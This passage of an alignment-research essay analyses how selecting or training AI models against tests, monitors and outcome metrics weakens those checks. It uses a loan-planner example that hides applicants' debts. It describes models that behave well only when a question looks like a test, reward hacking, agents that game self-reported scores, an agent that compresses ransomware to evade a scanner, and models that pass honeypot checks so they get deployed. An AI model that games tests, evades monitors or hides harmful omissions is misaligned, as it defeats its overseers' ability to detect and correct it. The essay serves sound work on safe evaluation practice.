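Suppose the lab instead penalizes failure during training. A misaligned model needs only a small change in its weights to pass, and the penalty favours that change. If all 100 models end up passing, a pass carries no information and the chance of alignment returns to 10%. MacDermott admits that this half of the argument is a judgement about how training behaves, not a theorem. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a similar judgement that Eliezer Yudkowsky made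 in 2022 about detectors that read a model's thoughts: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice asks strangers in the street, who have had no chance to prepare, so the first person who can translate it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to read it gets the translation from ChatGPT.

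The 50% figure therefore depends on the lab drawing its candidates without regard to the test. If it does, and the base rate is known, a pass on the hundredth model is as strong evidence as a pass on the first.

But a real lab doesn't know its base rate, and its ideas may all fail for the same reason. Suppose it thinks that either 19% or 1% of its ideas work, with equal probability, so the average is still 10%. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is about 25%, because the failures make it more likely that only 1% of the lab's ideas work.

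### When new recipes descend from old ones

MacDermott acknowledges that developers don't sample at random, since they use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. He still thinks this is much closer to random sampling than gradient descent is, because overfitting to validation data is a far smaller problem in practice than the theory allows. The image recognition benchmarks support his point about overfitting, but a search can weaken a test without overfitting to its particular questions.

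Suppose the lab takes one of the models that passed, changes its recipe slightly, and tests the new model. If the first model was aligned, assume that the second is too, so it passes 90% of the time. If the first was misaligned, it passed because of something the test misses, such as a habit of behaving well when a question looks like a test question. Let $s$ be the chance that the new model inherits this blind spot, and assume that without it the model passes 10% of the time. A second pass then multiplies the odds of alignment by

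$$\frac{0.9}{s+0.1(1-s)}$$

If $s$ is 0, the chance of alignment rises from 50% to 90%. If $s$ is 0.8, it rises only to 52%. If $s$ is 1, it falls to 47%, because every misaligned descendant passes while aligned ones sometimes fail.

Studying what passed has still helped the lab make good models more common. Half of the recipes in its second round descend from aligned models, compared with a tenth in the first. But the test has lost most of its ability to pick out good models as a result.

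Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes working in roughly this way. Developers would look for misalignment with many different methods, try to find the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training and try again. In an early example from the essay, developers of Claude 3.7 tested partly trained versions, found reward hacking in code and partly fixed it by changing the training. Each repetition puts some selection pressure on the tests. With a full set of excellent and varied tests, thousands of repetitions might do the tests no real harm, but with only two or three tests, an unlucky lab could fail after a handful of repetitions.

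Using more tests greatly reduces the chance that a misaligned model gets through. Suppose that nothing the lab tries ever produces an aligned model, and that each test independently misses a misaligned model 10% of the time. With two tests, one model in 100 gets through, so the chance that at least one has done so after 100 loops is 63%. With six tests, the chance after 1,000 loops is about 0.1%. Real tests share blind spots, so these figures are optimistic. Anthropic also suggests adding new tests late in the process, since earlier rounds can't have selected for models that pass a test that didn't exist yet.

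### The case for training on the test

A reply to MacDermott on the same forum accepts the arithmetic but argues that it doesn't settle which method to use. Let $A$ mean that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes the test. For any method of training,

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

The first factor on the right is how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones, and the second is the odds of alignment before testing. Training on the test can change both. In MacDermott's example, training cuts the first factor from 9 to 1 and leaves the second at 1 to 9. But if the same training made 60% of models aligned, it would do better than rejection, even though the test no longer separated aligned models from misaligned ones.

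That could happen if models acquire lasting values early in training, when they are too weak to fake a pass. A penalty for failing would then steer them towards good values at first, even if any capable misaligned model could pass later. The reply also points out that similar weights don't determine the direction of training. If the rest of the objective favours failing ten times as strongly as the penalty favours passing, the penalty will change little.

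The reply also disputes the sharp line between choosing by a measure and training on it. Almost everything correlates at least slightly with alignment, so an ordinary training objective already contains many rough measures of it. Even a lab that keeps its test out of training may be training on something very similar.

Rejecting models can also be expensive. If each run cost $10 billion, MacDermott's lab would spend about $56 billion on average to get one model that passes. A lab that could afford only one run might have to ship a model that failed. The reply recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to find and drop bad training ideas, and argues that this works better than only rejecting models. It probably does, but those tests then influence which recipes the lab uses, so later passes on the same tests are weaker evidence.

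In some experiments, training against detectors that read a model's internal activity made the model more honest, and in others the model learned to evade the detector, according to the 2026 review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*. The review's main rule is to reserve for validation some measures that are uncorrelated with those used in training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria, though they add that gradient descent generally learns more from the same data than evolution does.

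The reply is convincing against a blanket ban on training with tests, but it doesn't undermine MacDermott's narrower point that a test is most informative when it played no part in shaping the model.

### From misalignment tests to outcome metrics

A more basic problem for a process-supervised system is that high earnings can be evidence that a planner is leaving out old debts, whereas a pass on MacDermott's test is evidence of a good model.

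Suppose 2% of recipes produce a planner that leaves out debts. The lab draws recipes at random and ships the first planner whose earnings clear a fixed bar, which 90% of the planners with the omission and 45% of the others do. The share of shipped planners with the omission is then

$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.45}\approx 3.9\%$$

Although the lab has met MacDermott's condition exactly, the omission is still nearly twice as common as before. Random sampling preserves what the test measures, even when, as here, the test partly measures the wrong thing.

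Training on earnings would be worse, because it could teach the omission to planners that didn't have it. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent trained to make money at a computer discovers that it can send ransomware, and its developers scan all outgoing code for anything malicious. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A lab that only discarded agents caught by the scanner couldn't teach compression, but it would keep any agent that already compressed its code.

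*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts an AI's motivations by identifying which ones cause behaviour that gives them more influence over the deployed system. In this model, process supervision helps by ensuring that good outcomes don't cause a behaviour to be selected, though measured outcomes get somewhat worse. If the lab then ships whichever planner earned the most, good outcomes again partly cause a behaviour to be selected.

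Developers' choices can also work against bad motivations. For example, developers can credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward will accept, which reveals the problem before release, so the check selects against a motivation that training may have favoured. But a model that wants to be deployed for its own purposes has a reason to refuse and pass the check. According to the same post, process supervision doesn't make that kind of model less likely to be selected, and repeated checks could favour it if developers can't reliably recognize it.

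### From a final check to an automated search

Some uses of benchmark results can apply much more pressure than others. If a lab ships only a share $v$ of the planners it might have shipped, it can multiply the rate of any hidden behaviour by at most $1/v$. The table lists the uses from least pressure to most.

| Use of results | Example with the loan planner | Most it can multiply a hidden behaviour |
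|---|---|---|
| Final check | Measure earnings after deciding to release the planner | 1 |
| Veto | Reject a planner whose earnings would put it in the bottom tenth | 1.1 |
| One comparison | Keep the best of four supervision schemes | 4 |
| Repeated tuning | Keep the best of four, vary it, and repeat for ten rounds | About a million |
| Automated search | Let an AI agent read the results and rewrite the recipe hundreds of times | No useful limit |

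A final check can't change the planner it measures, although it may influence the next one. If a bad result could stop the release, the check acts as a veto.

A veto applies little selection pressure only when its bar is low. If only one planner in 128 can clear the bar, the veto selects as strongly as keeping the best of 128, no matter how long the lab takes to find that planner. A planner also gains nothing by exceeding a low bar, so an honest planner that earns enough will survive. In a ranking, it would lose to a slightly richer planner that hid its debts.

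Comparing four schemes once is stronger than a low veto, but it could raise the 2% rate to at most 8%, and only if planners with the omission won every comparison they entered. The limit for repeated tuning is too high to offer any protection in practice. Most labs would stay far below it, but repeated tuning allows a small omission to grow from round to round, which a single comparison can't do.

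Automated search adds speed and detailed feedback. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes AI agents that do machine learning research, reports that agents in such searches game self-reported scores. It also reports that using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner leads to more overfitting as the search gets longer.

A long search doesn't always overfit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly ask for feedback from the same validation set, and its title suggests they may be protected because their solutions have short descriptions. A lab might therefore prefer short instructions for its overseer, since these leave little room for details that matter only on the test. But brevity guards against gains that vanish on new data. The line favouring concise applications is also short, and the gain from leaving out debts would persist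 on new data.

### Limits a lab could adopt

A lab could choose its supervision scheme by the quality of the steps each scheme approves. Experts would review a sample of approved and rejected steps without knowing which scheme had judged them or what the planners earned, and the lab would keep the scheme with the fewest mistakes. In mathematics, such a review would have distinguished between reward models that looked almost the same when researchers compared them by final answers.

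Such reviews are expensive, and experts may share the overseer's blind spots. If nobody thinks to compare the loan applications with the applicants' full records, the experts will miss the omitted debts just as the overseer did. The lab would also be selecting on the experts' opinion, so a scheme could win by being unusually persuasive.

Fixing the number of comparisons in advance takes less effort. A lab that commits to comparing four schemes is limited to two bits of selection, as long as it looks only at which one won. It should also decide beforehand what to do if all four disappoint, because that is when someone will want to try a fifth. But the lab may then have to ship a mediocre planner or none at all, even if someone thinks of a promising scheme a week too late.

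A record of every comparison would show whether the lab kept to its limit. Choices multiply, so four schemes, three checkpoints and two prompts make 24 combinations, or 4.6 bits, even if three different teams made the choices and none of them thought it was running a search. The record should include runs that somebody stopped early after seeing the funding rate, and any results people read before rewriting the overseer's instructions. It can't capture everything, because engineers also draw on what they remember working at their last job.

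The lab should also keep one test that plays no part in any of these choices. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) calls held-out data "a promise about unavailable information" and gives an example of how easy it is to break that promise by accident. In a project on audio recordings, each row of data was a pair of performances. No pair appeared in both the training and held-out data, but the same performance could appear in a training pair and a held-out pair. A lab could make the same mistake by testing its planner on new businesses that apply to the same loan officers as in training.

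*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts misalignment from a model's training data, is a good example of the discipline required. Its final test used stronger models than any in the validation set. On the validation set, complex forecasting methods scored as high as 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing, and a simple one scored 0.92. The researchers realised that these scores couldn't tell them which method would work on stronger models, so they chose between methods by hiding each of the twelve training models in turn and predicting it from the others. The simple method did best. They froze every choice before using the test data, on which the simple method scored 0.79 and the complex ones scored 0.74 to 0.77.

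The unused test has to measure something other than earnings, or it will only confirm that the omission increases earnings. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) distinguishes new examples of a known requirement from new requirements, and measures how much success on the training requirements overstates success on the whole population of requirements. A small gap between the two is reassuring only when the model also does well on the training requirements, since a model may do equally badly on both.

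The paper's guarantees hold no matter how the developers arrived at the model, so they would cover a lab that chose its recipe by results. But fresh requirements are much harder to find than fresh loan applicants. If the score for each requirement lies between 0 and 1, then under a standard bound the lab would need about 185 independently drawn requirements to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. These requirements also have to come from a population that includes the requirement to disclose old debts.

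If the planner fails the unused test, the lab can abandon the planner or change the recipe and try again. If it tries again, it is using the test to reject recipes, and after a few rounds it will need a new test.

### The cost of leaving approval unchecked

The main objection to all these limits is that approval may be wrong. If nobody compares the overseer's judgements with results, the overseer could keep approving useless or harmful steps, and training would make the planner steadily better at proposing them. For example, a lab that refuses to look at the accounts will never find out that the large warehouses its overseer likes are losing money.

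Experts can misjudge plans in this way. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas for language-processing projects, 24 written by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 by human experts. Beforehand, experts had rated the AI's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the humans' 4.8. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from then scored the finished projects, giving the AI's ideas 4.1 and the humans' 4.8.

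With so few projects, the difference between the final scores could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' much larger drop almost certainly isn't. On most measures, the scores before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated. An overseer who approved ideas by their expected effectiveness would have favoured the AI's and gained nothing. A whole research project is much harder to judge than most steps, and the AI model is now old. Even so, the experts' mistake was discovered only because someone paid to have the ideas carried out.

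Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return an expert would go on to achieve after each step, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. So approval doesn't have to be perfect to produce a useful agent, but it does have to be accurate about what the expert would achieve, and a lab can hardly know whether it is without ever looking at results.

The researchers accept that their method may reduce performance. They expect it would rarely, if ever, find anything like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and top players first took for a blunder. For current systems they recommend better monitoring instead, because the risks don't yet justify the lost performance. A lab that follows this advice has less reason to impose strict limits on its choice of recipes today than it would with a much more capable planner.

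Heath's pilot runs show how hard it would be to ignore results completely. The learned overseers produced no reward hacking but very little of the intended behaviour. Heath varied the type of approval, the planning horizon, the amount of data and the calibration, and highlighted the best run, which is a choice by results. That choice was fairly safe because none of the settings with learned approval had brought back strong reward hacking, which left little hacking to select.

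Ought accepts small amounts of outcome optimization, so a compromise is possible. A lab could shortlist recipes by step quality and use earnings only to break the tie, as Ought's business adviser does with actions. With four recipes on the shortlist, earnings would contribute at most two bits. This rule would keep out schemes with flaws that reviewers can see, but it would not protect against the missing debts, because two recipes tie exactly when reviewers see no difference between them.

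It is safer for a lab to use results to start an investigation than to choose a recipe. If planners keep leasing warehouses that lose money, the lab can ask why the overseer approved the leases, and change the instructions only when it can explain why the new rule is better. The lab might also respond to the results with a rule to leave out old debts, but someone would have to write down the reason for it, and a reviewer could object. This check works less well for a vague rule, such as a preference for concise applications, because the rule has an innocent explanation as well as a profitable side effect.

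The lab could also pay more attention to signs of harm than to signs of success. Hiding old debts makes loans easier to get, but it probably leads to more defaults and complaints from banks. Rejecting planners with high default rates would therefore discourage the hiding of debts that ranking by earnings encourages. But defaults take years to appear, and a lab that repeatedly tuned its recipes to reduce complaints might end up with planners whose omissions the banks never discover.
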